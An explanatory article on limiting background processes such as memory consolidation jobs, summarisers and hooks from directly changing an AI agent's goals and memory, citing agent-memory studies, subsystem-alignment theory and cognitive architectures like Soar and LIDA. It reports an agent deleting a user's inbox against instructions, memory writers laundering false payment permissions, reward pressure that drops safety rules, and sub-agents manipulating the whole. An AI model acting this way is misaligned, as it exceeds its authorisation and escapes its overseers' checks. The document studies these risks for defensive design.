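# Constraining background processes from directly altering an AI agent's goals and memory

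## What a background process is in an AI agent

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps. The model reads the task, writes out what it will do next, uses a tool such as web search or email, reads the result and continues. A supervisor can follow the agent's work by reading this text. Many agents also have background processes, which run outside the text, such as a job that tidies the agent's notes at night or a timer that starts the agent every half hour. Some of these processes can change the agent's memory, goals or next action, and a supervisor who reads only the text may never learn of the change. Constraining background processes means designing the agent so that they cannot make such changes alone. For instance, the designer can deny them write access or require a person to approve their changes.

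### The parts of an agent

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop". The loop is ordinary software that sends text to the model, carries out any tool request that comes back, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The model retains nothing between calls, so everything that should influence its answer has to be in the context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once.

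Long tasks don't fit in the context window, and users expect an agent to remember what it learned in earlier sessions. Designers therefore give the agent stores outside the model. The *goal store* is the text or data that states the agent's goals and the rules it must follow. Often it is just a file of standing instructions that the program places in the context window at the start. The *memory store* holds notes or records that persist between sessions.

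Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes one turn of the loop as a pair of equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

Here π is the decision-maker, usually a language model. It chooses the action a at step t based on the current input x, the goals g and what the reading procedure R has retrieved from the memory M. The writing procedure U then updates the memory using its previous state, the input, the action, the feedback o from the environment and any reward r. According to Du, U in a well-designed system also removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes entries, as well as adding them. Each action depends on the memory and affects what is written to it next, so a single bad write can do damage many steps later.

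Neither equation changes the goals. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) also holds the task specification fixed within a task unless it states otherwise. In these formal models, the agent's goals stay constant while its memory changes, and its actions depend on both.

The *main reasoning stream* is the sequence of written thoughts and decisions through which the agent works on its task, and people can in principle read it. A *background process* is any part of the agent's system that runs outside that stream. The same software may run both. When a conversation in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approaches the limit of the context window, the program has the model summarise the history, and the agent continues from the summary and the five files it opened most recently. This summarising is a background process, even though the same model does the programming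 in the main reasoning stream.

### Four kinds of background process

Maintenance jobs rewrite the memory store. They merge entries that repeat each other, resolve conflicts and discard what seems of little use, usually while the agent is idle. Hu and colleagues call this stage memory evolution, and separate it from the formation of new memories and their retrieval. The common name is consolidation, though some companies call it dreaming. In a harmless example from Du, a user corrects the format of a date on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and the three episodes become one statement that the user prefers day, month, year. Consolidation is useful because it turns episodes into rules, but Du finds it poorly developed because it typically relies on either handwritten rules or periodic summaries by a language model, both of which are fragile and hard to validate.

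Only some writes to memory happen in the background. Some agents manage memory by fixed rules, such as summarising after a set number of turns or deleting entries after a set number of days. In others, the model decides for itself and calls a memory tool, or follows a policy that developers trained into it by rewarding good outcomes. When the model calls the memory tool in the middle of its task, the write appears in the main reasoning stream, where a supervisor can see it.

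Summarisers and retrieval rankers can determine what the agent sees without changing the memory store. Engineers call replacing a long history with a summary "compaction". AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview of these techniques, describes the summary as a "lossy boundary" because details can be lost there. Du gives the example of an agent that has 50 exchanges a day. After a week, its 350 exchanges have gone through at least three rounds of compression. An instruction from the first day, such as "never call the production database directly", may survive the first round but be lost by the third because it came up so rarely.

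Something similar seems to have happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. She had connected her inbox to OpenClaw, an agent program that people can run on their own computers, and told it to confirm before acting. In her post, which Willison (2026) reproduced, she described watching it delete her mail, failing to stop it from her phone and running to the computer that hosted it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempted deletion, while Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that Yue lost the entire inbox. Goldman also reported that the same workflow had run for weeks in a test inbox. Yue's own explanation was that compaction had dropped her instruction. If she is right, the agent may not have reasoned badly, because the rule was missing from the text the model read.

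A ranker can also hide a record by giving it a low score. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a simulated town called Smallville in 2023. According to the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, a language model rated each character's memories for importance and picked out the relevant ones. A memory with a low score stayed in the store but was less likely to influence the character's plans.

Helper agents, hooks and timers run alongside the main task or start work when no user has asked for it. A lead agent may send out sub-agents, each with its own context window. Anthropic says a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments in which models read text, and often returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The lead agent bases its decisions on that summary. A hook is a script that runs whenever a certain event occurs, and a timer starts work at a set time. OpenClaw's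 *Automation* explains how to choose among such mechanisms. OpenClaw also has a "heartbeat", which checks things like the inbox and calendar every 30 minutes, and keeps a record of all detached work for people to inspect. Anthropic's Claude Code lets a repeating task continue after the user has detached from a background session. A timer may only open a new turn in the main reasoning stream, in which case the decisions stay readable, but a hook that runs its own script can act with no written reasoning.

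Other processes happen inside the model, namely the computation that produces each word and any training that changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Hu and colleagues count weights and hidden internal states, as well as text, as forms of agent memory. An agent that learns through its weights therefore acquires memories that nobody can read as text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call the beliefs, desires and plans written as readable sentences in an agent's files its personal processes, and the largely uninterpretable network computations that produce those sentences its subpersonal processes. They compare the agent to a human, whose plans make sense to other people although the connections between the person's neurons do not. The nightly memory job falls between the two kinds of process, since it runs out of sight but adds a readable sentence to the agent's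 beliefs.

### An agent that pays invoices

In an invented example, a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The goal store contains the rule "ask a person before paying more than 1,000 euros". Over some months, one supplier sends 40 invoices above that limit. The agent asks about each one, and each time a person in the finance department looks at the invoice and approves it.

A nightly job searches the records for patterns. It finds that all 40 requests to pay one supplier were approved, and writes a note to the memory store saying "payments to this supplier are pre-approved". The next morning, an invoice for 1,800 euros arrives from that supplier. The agent looks up the supplier, finds the note and pays. In its main reasoning stream, it notes that the amount is over the limit, that approval already exists and that payment can go ahead. Each of these steps is sound given the note, and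 a supervisor who reads them will see that the agent knows the rule and appears to follow it.

The job counted correctly, but it wrongly treated 40 separate invoice decisions as one decision about the supplier, a decision that nobody in the finance department had made. If the forty-first invoice is a duplicate or has a changed bank account number, the person who would have noticed never sees it.

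A background process can change an agent's goals, memories or actions, and the nightly job could have done its damage through any of them. A *direct write* is a change to a store that takes effect without passing through the main reasoning stream, a reviewer or a person. Under *proposal and commit*, by contrast, a background process may only suggest a change, and something else decides whether it takes effect. Similarly, a process may carry out an action or only prepare it.

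| What the nightly job changes | The change takes effect at once | The job only proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | It raises the limit in the rule file from 1,000 to 5,000 euros. | It drafts the higher limit, and the head of finance accepts or rejects it. |
| Memories | It writes the "pre-approved" note, and the agent reads it the next morning. | It places the note in a queue with the 40 approvals attached. The agent cannot read the note until a reviewer admits it. |
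| Actions | It pays a waiting invoice at three in the morning. | It prepares the payment and leaves it for a person to release. |

How well a proposal is judged depends on who decides on it. If the main reasoning stream reviews the "pre-approved" note, it will use the same 40 approvals that led to the nightly job's error, and may well make the same mistake. A person in the finance department would at least know what the approvals had been for.

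Some commercial platforms already let developers control who can write to an agent's memory. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, developers can make one store read-only for the agents that share it while leaving others writable, and a log records which agent and session each memory came from. Read-only access prevents those agents from writing to the store directly. The log offers weaker protection because an agent may act on a memory before anyone checks the log.

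### Stated goals and effective goals

An auditor who opens the goal store will find the rule about 1,000 euros exactly as the company wrote it. This rule is the agent's *stated goal*. Its *effective goal* is what it actually pursues, given its stated goal, beliefs and habits. The effective goal is now to ask a person before paying more than 1,000 euros, except when paying one supplier. In Du's equations, g and π are the same as the day before, but M is different, so the same invoice leads to a different action.

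*LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* argues that new beliefs can change how an agent applies its values, even if the values stay the same. For example, an agent instructed to be helpful and harmless to people might store the conclusion that some animals or AI systems count as people, and it would then behave differently under the same instruction. The essay's only evidence was anecdotes from chatbots, and it called for experiments.

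*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) tests a setup similar to the invoice case. One language model, the writer, kept a memory of who was allowed to do what in an organisation. A second model, the executor, received only that memory and a request, while a hidden ledger recorded what the history actually permitted. In a purchasing case, an approver allows a buyer to order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to 6,000 dollars, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, a purchasing record that cannot grant permission lists the caterer under lunches and reception refreshments. The writer copies this wider category into memory, so an order for refreshments now looks legitimate.

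When writers kept structured records and updated them piece by piece, they created false permissions of this sort for up to 45.4% of the unauthorised requests. Executors given a false permission acted on it in 99.0% of trials. When the researchers replaced it with the correct record, the unauthorised action occurred in 1 of 390 trials. Swapping one executor for the other changed the results by less than a percentage point, which suggests that a more careful main model would not have helped much. Writers of structured records that read the whole history in one pass, instead of updating piece by piece as a nightly job does, reduced unauthorised actions from 27.7% to 0.8% on average. The cases are synthetic, and Cerruti and colleagues deliberately put stale and misleading statements into the histories, so the 45.4% does not estimate how often this would happen in offices. The 99.0% depends less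 on that choice, because it measures what an executor does once the false permission is there. The researchers conclude that memory is part of an agent's "effective authorization policy".

The invoice note has also lost its source, since the word "pre-approved" doesn't show whether a manager or a script made the judgement. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested for this loss with 350 pairs of histories. In each pair, the same claim came from the user in one history and from a source that could not authorise its later use in the other. They ran seven methods of writing memories on seven models, and in 48 of the 49 combinations some memories implied more authority than their source had. The remaining combination stored none of the unauthorised claims. Models given memories stripped of their source took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases on average. The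 figure was 16.9% in a test of the whole chain from history to action, where many claims never reached the memory.

The shift can also be sudden. In a customer-service experiment in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an agent's safety held steady until round 60, then collapsed. In the ten rounds before that, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hold that people can tell what an agent's goal is from its beliefs and desires. The invoice case supports this, provided that somebody reads the memory store as well as the rule file and recognises a dangerous note on sight. Dangerous notes are hard to recognise on sight. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), agents did minor coding chores for users who told them to stop asking for confirmation. The agents then wrote notes for later sessions, and a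 model rated 599 of these notes and found 93.0% broader than the instruction. On simulated high-stakes tasks, two Claude models with such notes skipped a required check in 35 to 81% of episodes, compared with less than 1% without them. However, the breadth of a note did not reliably predict how much harm it did.

In these experiments, the agent wrote the notes itself with a memory tool while it worked, and no background process took part. Even an unedited transcript of the earlier session raised the rate of unsafe actions to between 10 and 60%. Preventing background processes from writing to the memory store would therefore not stop agents from reading too much into a past permission. It would ensure that a note such as "pre-approved" enters the store through the main reasoning stream or a reviewer, where someone could object before the agent acts on it.

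## Why one part of an agent may work against the whole

The nightly job that wrote "payments to this supplier are pre-approved" made a mistake in reasoning, and a job that reasoned better might have avoided it. But if looser rules raise the score by which developers judge the job, better reasoning doesn't help, because a more capable job will loosen the rules more effectively. Theorists described this kind of conflict inside an agent before language-model agents came into use.

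### Subsystem alignment

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) survey the open problems in the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in. Such an agent has to break a problem into smaller computations, each with a narrower aim than the agent's own goal. They use the term *subsystem alignment* for keeping these parts from working against each other. In one of their examples, an agent that aims to save the world starts a sub-agent to make money. The sub-agent might suggest plans that seem only to make money but would destroy the world to make more.

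Giving every part of an agent the whole goal would defeat the purpose of dividing the work. If the part of a house-building agent that plans stairs had to consider everything about the house, it would be a second house-building agent. The part therefore gets a simpler substitute goal, which can diverge from the real one. Demski and Garrabrant ask how to tell a part to do X rather than "convince the wider system that I'm doing X". This difficulty is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once something optimises for it.

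Developers also create parts by search. They train many versions of a program and keep those that score well, without knowing how they work. A program chosen this way may optimise for something that merely correlated with a high score during training. Demski and Garrabrant call such a program a mesa-optimiser. They think subsystem alignment might not be very hard for parts that people design entirely, but they doubt that people can design every part that way. A nightly job with a handwritten prompt is only partly designed, since the language model that runs it came from training.

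### Two subsystems of unequal strength

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the problem with a deliberately crude agent. Its epistemic subsystem maintains a model of the world and optimises it for accuracy. Its instrumental subsystem pursues the goal and uses that model to track its progress.

The instrumental subsystem measures its success by what the epistemic subsystem believes. The epistemic subsystem may come to believe that the goal is nearly reached because the world has changed, or because it has received false evidence. While the instrumental subsystem is weak, it can only change the world. Once it becomes much more capable than the epistemic subsystem, it can also produce false evidence, which may be easier but leaves the agent believing it has made progress when it hasn't.

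An overly strong epistemic subsystem could do damage too. In a comment under Demski and Garrabrant's *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), an earlier version of the argument on the forum LessWrong, Garrabrant suggested that the subsystem could sacrifice a little accuracy and alter its picture of the world so that whatever relies on that picture gives the subsystem more control. It could then use that control to make the world more predictable, in the extreme case by destroying everything surprising. Garrabrant considered this unrealistic and expected real systems to go wrong in more random ways. Another commenter, Davidmanheim, gave plainer examples, such as a self-driving car that may not know whether hitting a pedestrian at 35 miles per hour injures or kills, but should not collect data to find out.

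Demski and Garrabrant conclude that a design should have *robustness to relative scale*, meaning that it doesn't depend on its parts being similarly powerful. Garrabrant gives an example in *Robustness to Scale* (2018) of a system in which one part suggests plans and another looks for problems in them. If the first part becomes much stronger, it may find plans that exploit the second part's weaknesses. A commenter, adamShimi, doubted that this kind of robustness is fundamental, because parts that developers train in the same way should remain about equally strong. That is a fair point about systems whose parts learn together, but developers sometimes train a memory job alone and leave the rest of the agent unchanged.

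### Rewarding a memory job for later success

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Dreamer*, trained a consolidation job in this way. After each session, a fixed language model adds notes to the memory store. At regular intervals, the job takes the new notes and any older ones that the agent has recently used, looks up the sessions they came from and writes a replacement set. An old note in this group survives only if the job writes its content again. The reward for a replacement set S is

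r = U(S) + α (U(S) − E[U(S′)])

where U is the agent's average score on a set of test tasks, S′ is the same set with a random share of the notes hidden, E is the average over many such hidings, and α is a weight. The term in brackets is large when hiding notes makes the agent worse. It is near zero for duplicates and negative for notes that get in the way. On ScienceWorld, a benchmark of simulated science tasks, the agent succeeded in 41.1% of cases, 7 points more than with the best alternative, and its memory was 12 times smaller.

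In the crude two-part agent, the instrumental subsystem had to deceive the epistemic one to change its beliefs. A job like Auto-Dreamer writes the agent's beliefs directly, so it can change them without deception. But its score comes from the test environment, so a note falsely claiming that a task is finished would not raise that score.

Suppose the company trained its nightly job with this reward on 100 test invoices, giving one point for each invoice the agent pays before the test ends. Twenty invoices, all from the same supplier, exceed the limit of 1,000 euros. Nobody answers the agent's questions about ten of them in time, so it pays 90 invoices in total. Five of the smaller invoices name a new bank account, and nobody would answer questions about those either. The table shows what happens when the job adds one note to this memory.

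| Note added | Invoices paid without it | Invoices paid with it | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Payments to this supplier are pre-approved" | 90 | 100 | Raises it |
| "Each approval covers only one invoice" | 90 | 90 | None |
| "Ask before paying into a new bank account" | 90 | 85 | Lowers it |

The false note scores best. The true note about approvals has no effect on the score, so the reward does not favour keeping it when the job rewrites the store. The rule about bank accounts counts as harmful because the formula measures harm only in lost points. If a user had given that rule in conversation and the agent had kept it only as a memory, training would favour versions of the job that drop it, even if the job had no intention of breaking rules. Ye and colleagues did not set out to test permissions, and the notes they describe cover things like how to cool an object in a fridge.

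Other rewards create the same pressure. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) trains a controller for an agent's memory with a reward for success, a penalty for failure and a bonus of λ · max(0, 1 − T/Tₘₐₓ) for finishing in few steps T. Each extra step lowers the reward by λ/Tₘₐₓ until the bonus reaches zero. If the invoice agent used this reward, asking the finance department a question would lower its score even when the answer was yes. User ratings are no safer as a guide. *ANCHOR* (2026) warns that agents learn shortcuts from memories of high task success or user satisfaction, and that both can diverge from what the affected people need. *Your Agent May Misevolve* calls the result deployment-time reward hacking. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that even memories from harmless tasks can make agents less safe.

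Subtracting points for broken rules works only for violations that occur in the tests, and many rules exist for rare events. If one invoice in 1,000 is forged, about nine out of ten test sets of 100 invoices will contain no forgery, and the rule about bank accounts will still seem to have only drawbacks. *DeltaMem* (2026) argues for judging the memory update directly, partly because later tasks can't cover every entry. Its reward uses a form of Levenshtein distance, which counts the edits needed to turn one text into another. A convenient falsehood would then not raise the job's score, provided that the memory used for comparison is correct.

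### Do the parts need goals of their own?

In a comment on Demski and Garrabrant's 2018 post, Rohin Shah objected that the argument seems to assume the parts have long-term goals. A part could instead pursue its subgoal for a limited time, with a restricted set of actions or using only normal strategies. For example, when Shah writes a post, he tries to make it good and rarely thinks about his overall goals, but he doesn't recheck every word or compress every sentence to make it as good as possible.

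*Embedded Agency* partly answers this objection. A designer can search for good stairs without building something that cares about stairs, but a sufficiently powerful search may still produce a mesa-optimiser, and acting like an agent is useful for almost any objective a mesa-optimiser might have. It is unclear how far this applies to current memory jobs. Auto-Dreamer's job already works within limits like Shah's, since it has a small set of tools and stops after a fixed number of turns. Shah's objection is a reason to think such a job is less likely to scheme against the agent, but it doesn't affect the invoice calculation, which requires only a score and the ability to write. A time limit on the job also doesn't limit how long its notes last, so a job that runs for two minutes can leave a false permission that the agent follows for a year.

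Another commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that engineers handle many Goodhart problems without new theory by restricting what a component can output. One of nostalgebraist's own models could only choose which items to show a user, so even a superhuman system in its place could have done little harm. Davidmanheim replied that the underlying difficulty remains whether the component is clever or simple, because nobody can give it the full objective. Both points apply to background processes. A job that can only mark two notes as duplicates is much safer than one that writes free text. But a narrow output protects the agent only if every choice within it is harmless, and a ranker that only chooses which notes the agent sees can still leave out the one that says "never call the production database directly".

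### Adversarial parts in efficient agents

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered whether an ideal agent could avoid the problem altogether in two posts in February 2017. The term at the time for a part that optimises for something else was "daemon". LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* illustrates it with natural selection, which optimises for reproductive fitness but produced humans, who can pursue other goals.

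In the first post, *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (Taylor, 2017), an agent wants a rocket that reaches Neptune. It simulates an alien civilisation and asks it for a design. The aliens know how to build the rocket, while the agent can only check whether a design works. They supply one that reaches Neptune but also carries robots serving the aliens' values. The agent accepts it because it prefers a treacherous rocket to none. If the agent knew everything the aliens knew, it would ignore their advice and choose the best design itself. A part can therefore manipulate the whole only if it knows something the whole does not.

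Twelve days later, Taylor argued that an agent cannot always close this gap, because seeing everything its parts know may take too much computation. She concluded that a maximally efficient agent will probably contain some daemons and use part of its resources for defence, much as an animal maintains an immune system. The resources needed may also grow with the number of levels. She compared this to the world spending more on security against nations, nations against cities and cities against individuals. If each of five nested levels multiplied the resources needed by 1.1, the total would rise by 61%.

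The claim remains informal, and there is an intuition against it. *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* considers whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a daemon, but doesn't settle the matter. A daemon has to work out whether solving the problem serves its own ends. A circuit that skipped this step and simply solved the problem would be smaller, so the smallest one may contain no daemon. Even if the intuition is right, developers of agents don't search for the smallest program. They train large networks, and nothing guarantees that training removes this extra step.

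### Parts that cooperate

Jan Kulveit and Richard Ngo both consider it normal for an agent to have conflicting parts. In *Hierarchical Agency: A Missing Piece in AI Alignment*, Kulveit says it is useful to regard both a company and its departments, or both a state and its citizens, as agents. He sees people in the same way. Some live under what he calls an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motives, while he tries to find arrangements in which his different desires can trust the whole. He wants a mathematical theory that could express, for example, what it means for the whole to be kind to its parts.

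Ngo's *Coalitional agency* treats an agent's goals as subagents that bargain with each other. A simple subagent may keep its influence after others become much more intelligent, because it secured that influence early. Ngo's childhood goals still affect him in this way. He acknowledges that the idea is speculative. It assumes that the subagents understand their situation, which is less plausible the smaller they are and unlikely for a summariser or a nightly job. It also assumes that they can make agreements which later versions of the agent will keep.

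Cooperation also has mathematical limits. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent each part i as a probability distribution Pᵢ over outcomes. A part favours the outcomes to which it gives high probability. The whole combines the parts by multiplication:

P(o) ∝ ∏ᵢ Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ

The weights β add up to one, and a part gains from joining if the average of log Pᵢ is higher under P than under Pᵢ. With only two outcomes, two parts that disagree can never both gain. If one gives "pay" a probability of 60% and the other 80%, the combined probability lies between the two, and the second part loses. With three or more outcomes, all the parts can gain, but for some sets of parts, no weights make this possible. A part can also gain while one of its own subparts loses. Lee and colleagues caution that the parts in their model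 need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a real network.

### Forbidding direct writes or only monitoring them

A ban on direct writes can stop a bad note before the agent reads it, whereas monitoring may catch it only after the agent has made a payment. A LessWrong article on the "non-adversarial principle" would treat both measures as secondary. It advises designers not to run a computation that searches for ways to harm them, and to add barriers only as a fallback, like the containment shell of a nuclear power plant. For a memory job, that means correcting the reward before restricting access. But the corrected reward may miss the cases a rule is meant to cover, as the forged invoices show, so the fallback is still needed.

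The ban is more robust to relative scale than a monitor is. Ordinary file permissions stop a capable job as well as a weak one, provided that it cannot break the software enforcing them, whereas a monitor has to recognise each bad note. Relative capability still matters somewhat under the ban, because the reviewer must judge the job's proposals. Taylor's rocket suggests that the reviewer needs the information that the job had. Auto-Dreamer's notes record their *provenance*, or where they came from, by linking to the original sessions. With such links, a reviewer could check the "pre-approved" note against the 40 approvals.

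Monitoring a job for some months without finding a problem gives a company little evidence about how the job will handle a situation that hasn't come up yet, such as the first forged invoice. *Embedded Agency* describes a program that should print only ones, where a zero would be a catastrophe and nobody can understand the code. Some programs of length L print ones for a very long time before the first zero. To be certain about a program from its output alone, an observer would have to wait for a number of steps that grows faster than any computable function of L. This is a worst case, and notes in plain language are easier to inspect than unreadable code.

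The other arguments don't justify a ban on every direct write. If Taylor is right that the burden of defence multiplies across levels, reviewing each merged duplicate would be wasteful, and monitoring is enough where an error is minor and reversible. Shah and nostalgebraist favour narrow tasks and outputs. Ngo suggests clear boundaries between subagents' responsibilities, since an organisation in which everyone has a say in everything tends to decay. Together these points favour a partial ban, under which the nightly job may merge facts on its own but may only propose, not write, notes that grant, widen or remove a permission.

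It is hard to tell a recorded fact from an approval. A background job with permission to record facts could write "The finance department has approved all 40 invoices from this supplier" directly to the agent's memory. The statement is true, but an agent that reads it before paying the forty-first invoice may treat it as approval for that invoice too.

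## Cognitive architectures that send lasting changes through one central step

A record that the finance department approved 40 invoices does no harm until the agent draws a conclusion from it that it keeps using after those invoices are settled. Designers of cognitive architectures worked on how to control such lasting changes long before anyone built agents from language models. A cognitive architecture is a software design for a whole mind, with the same set of memories and processes for every task. Many of these processes run at once, so the designer must decide which of them can make lasting changes. Soar, ACT-R and LIDA, three well-known architectures, make many of these changes through a single step in a repeating cycle, though some kinds of learning bypass that step.

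### Soar's decision cycle

Soar dates from the early 1980s and has controlled robots and computer game characters. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes Soar's skills as if-then rules that respond to a working memory, which holds the agent's perceptions, goals and intermediate results. All rules whose conditions match working memory fire at the same time, but they can only propose *operators*, which are actions such as moving a block or looking up a fact, and state preferences among them. A fixed procedure then uses these preferences to select one operator.

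The Soar manual explains the cycle with three blocks, A, B and C, that lie on a table. The program has to build a tower with A on B and B on C. One cycle has five phases:

1. *Input.* Soar adds any new data from its sensors to working memory.
2. *Proposal.* Rules note that all three blocks are clear, meaning that nothing lies on top of them. Other rules propose the six possible moves. Rules keep firing until none has anything to add.
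3. *Decision.* The fixed procedure selects one move, for example B onto C.
4. *Application.* Rules for the selected move record that B is on C and no longer on the table.
5. *Output.* Soar sends any commands to the outside world, for instance to a robot arm.

After the fourth phase, C is no longer clear. Soar removes the old conclusion automatically once a block lies on C, so no rule has to delete it. The manual calls this *i-support*, meaning that a conclusion lasts only while the rule that produced it still matches. The fact that B is on C has *o-support*, where the "o" stands for operator. It stays in working memory after the move, even though the rule that recorded it required C to be clear and no longer matches. A rule can create a lasting fact like this only by applying an operator that Soar has selected.

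An invoice agent built like this could treat "approved" as a conclusion with i-support. A rule would mark an invoice as approved only while working memory contained a person's approval of that invoice, amount and bank account. If the supplier then sent a new account number, the mark would disappear and the agent would have to ask again. The nightly job's note "payments to this supplier are pre-approved" has no such support, since it is text that stays in the store even if the reasons for it no longer hold. For this to work, the designer has to write down what an approval depends on. If the rule left out the bank account, the invoice would stay marked as approved after the account number changed.

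Soar also protects the choice of operator. Only the decision procedure can write the selected operator into working memory. Rules can still veto an operator with a "prohibit" preference, which removes it from the candidates whatever other preferences favour it.

When the preferences don't settle the choice, or no rule can carry out the selected operator, Soar reaches an *impasse* and opens a substate, a separate workspace where it can reason about the problem. According to Laird, a substate has no direct access to perception or movement. It can act on the outside world only through the top state, so that reasoning there can monitor its actions. A language-model agent would have a similar safeguard if its sub-agents could draft emails and payments but only the lead agent could send them.

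### ACT-R's buffers

ACT-R, which researchers mainly use to model human behaviour, has an even narrower central step. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes ACT-R's working memory as a fixed set of *buffers*. Each buffer can hold one chunk, a small bundle of labelled values such as a supplier, an amount and a date. The modules for perception, memory and movement run independently, but the rules can read and change only what is in the buffers. One rule fires at a time, and in models of human behaviour each firing takes about 50 milliseconds.

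To recall a fact, a rule sends a request to the memory module, which searches for the best match and places it in the memory buffer. The fact affects the agent's reasoning only when another rule responds to it. The goal has a separate buffer, so a recalled memory can alter the goal only if a rule makes the change. An observer who recorded the buffers and the rule that fired at each step would see every fact that step could have used.

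Limiting an agent's working memory may, however, create more lasting writes to supervise. Soar can keep any number of intermediate results in working memory, while an ACT-R agent has to put many of them into long-term memory and retrieve them later.

In *A Proposal for a Language Model Based Cognitive Architecture*, Knowles, Witbrock and colleagues (2023) adapt the idea of buffers to language models. In their design, one module produces the actions that add, alter or remove items in working memory, and a queue executes these actions in order. They had not yet built the system. Such a queue would give a supervisor one place to look for changes, but it would not check whether they were right.

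### LIDA's broadcasts

LIDA (Learning Intelligent Decision Agent) is mainly the work of the computer scientist Stan Franklin. It builds on global workspace theory, an account of consciousness. The theory assumes that the brain contains many specialised networks that work unconsciously, and that a fleeting memory, the global workspace, distributes its contents to them (Baars and Franklin, 2003). *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle* uses the image of a theatre in which only one bright spot on the stage is conscious and the rest is dark.

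LIDA turns this theory into a cycle. The agent first forms an understanding of its situation from its senses and memories. Small independent programs then each search for the content relevant to them and form coalitions that compete for the workspace. The system broadcasts the winning content to its memory and action processes, and learning, action or both follow. Franklin, in *LIDA*, justifies this bottleneck by arguing that there are too many possible combinations of memories, perceptions and actions for an agent with limited resources to consider them all.

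In LIDA, information is "conscious" when the system has broadcast it to all its parts, whether or not the agent feels anything. LIDA's designers hypothesise that significant learning requires this broadcast. If an agent followed this rule, its memory processes could form lasting beliefs only from material that the other processes had also received. A process that monitored payment rules, for example, would have a chance to react to the word "pre-approved".

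The hypothesis that learning requires a broadcast is stronger than the cycle itself. *Cognitive modeling, ecological psychology, and musical improvisation* describes how a broadcast leads to learning, which doesn't rule out learning without one. *Conceptual Commitments of the LIDA Model of Cognition* (2014) presents the assumptions that such models need as tentative hypotheses. Some actions in LIDA can take place without a broadcast, so LIDA is stricter about learning than about acting. A company that requires approval for every large payment but lets a nightly job write anything has the opposite arrangement.

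*A Cognitive Science Based Machine Learning Architecture*, by D'Mello, Franklin and colleagues, describes LIDA's three learning mechanisms as continuously active. The agent chooses actions such as moving an arm, but it doesn't choose what to store from a broadcast. Content competes for the workspace by salience, so a striking falsehood could win and affect what the agent learns.

*DeepThought* (Oliveira, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2023) proposes an unimplemented architecture that applies global workspace theory to language models. A learning module suggests actions to a supervisor module, which may or may not attend to them. Only material that has received attention enters the long-term record of experiences, which the system can later use to describe its own reasoning. But the system's general knowledge and skills are stored in its models' parameters, which training changes slowly and outside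 that record.

### Changes that happen without a decision

All three architectures learn automatically in some ways. The table shows what triggers the main lasting changes in Soar and ACT-R.

| Architecture | Lasting change | Trigger | Does the agent decide on the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soar | A new fact in semantic memory, the store of general knowledge | The agent stores it deliberately | Yes |
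| Soar | A new snapshot in episodic memory, the store of experiences | Every decision ends with one | No |
| Soar | A new rule | A substate produces a result | No, once a developer has switched this learning on |
| Soar | A new value for an action | The agent receives feedback on its actions | No |
| ACT-R | A new chunk in long-term memory | A buffer clears | Only indirectly, when a rule clears the buffer |
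| ACT-R | A new rule that merges two old ones | Two rules fire in sequence | No |
| Both | A stronger or weaker memory | The agent uses the memory or leaves it unused | No |

Soar learns rules by *chunking*. When a substate produces a result, Soar traces back through the rules that led to it and finds the facts outside the substate on which the result depended. These facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. According to *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of the Soar manual, the new rule enters memory immediately, but chunking is off by default. The next time a similar problem comes up, the rule solves it in one step without the agent opening a substate. For some robots, chunking can replace hundreds of rule firings with one. The agent becomes faster, but an observer no longer sees the reasoning that used to come before the answer.

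A learned rule can also be too broad. Suppose a programmer uses a preference to tell the agent to try a certain operator only after everything else has failed, and the operator then produces a good result. Older versions of chunking left such preferences out when they traced a result back, so the learned rule could include the result but not the condition that everything else had failed. The nightly job's note lost its condition in much the same way. Soar's developers responded by making chunking trace the relevant preferences too. They also made the rules more general, and an arithmetic program that used to learn 1,263 rules now learns 8. Each of the 8 covers far more cases, so a mistake in one would affect more of them.

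Laird says that the current method makes rules correct relative to the reasoning in the substate. If that reasoning starts from a mistake, chunking will preserve the mistake. This could matter in the system that *CogRec* (2025) describes, which combines Soar with a language model to recommend products. When the system's own rules don't settle a decision, it queries the language model, and chunking turns the answer into a permanent rule. Similar cases then cause no impasse, so the system doesn't query the model again, and one bad answer could affect many recommendations.

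Reinforcement learning changes what an agent prefers. In Soar, some rules attach a number Q to an operator, which estimates the future reward from choosing it. After each choice, Soar adjusts the number. In a standard method that Soar supports, the adjustment is

Q ← Q + α (r + γQ′ − Q)

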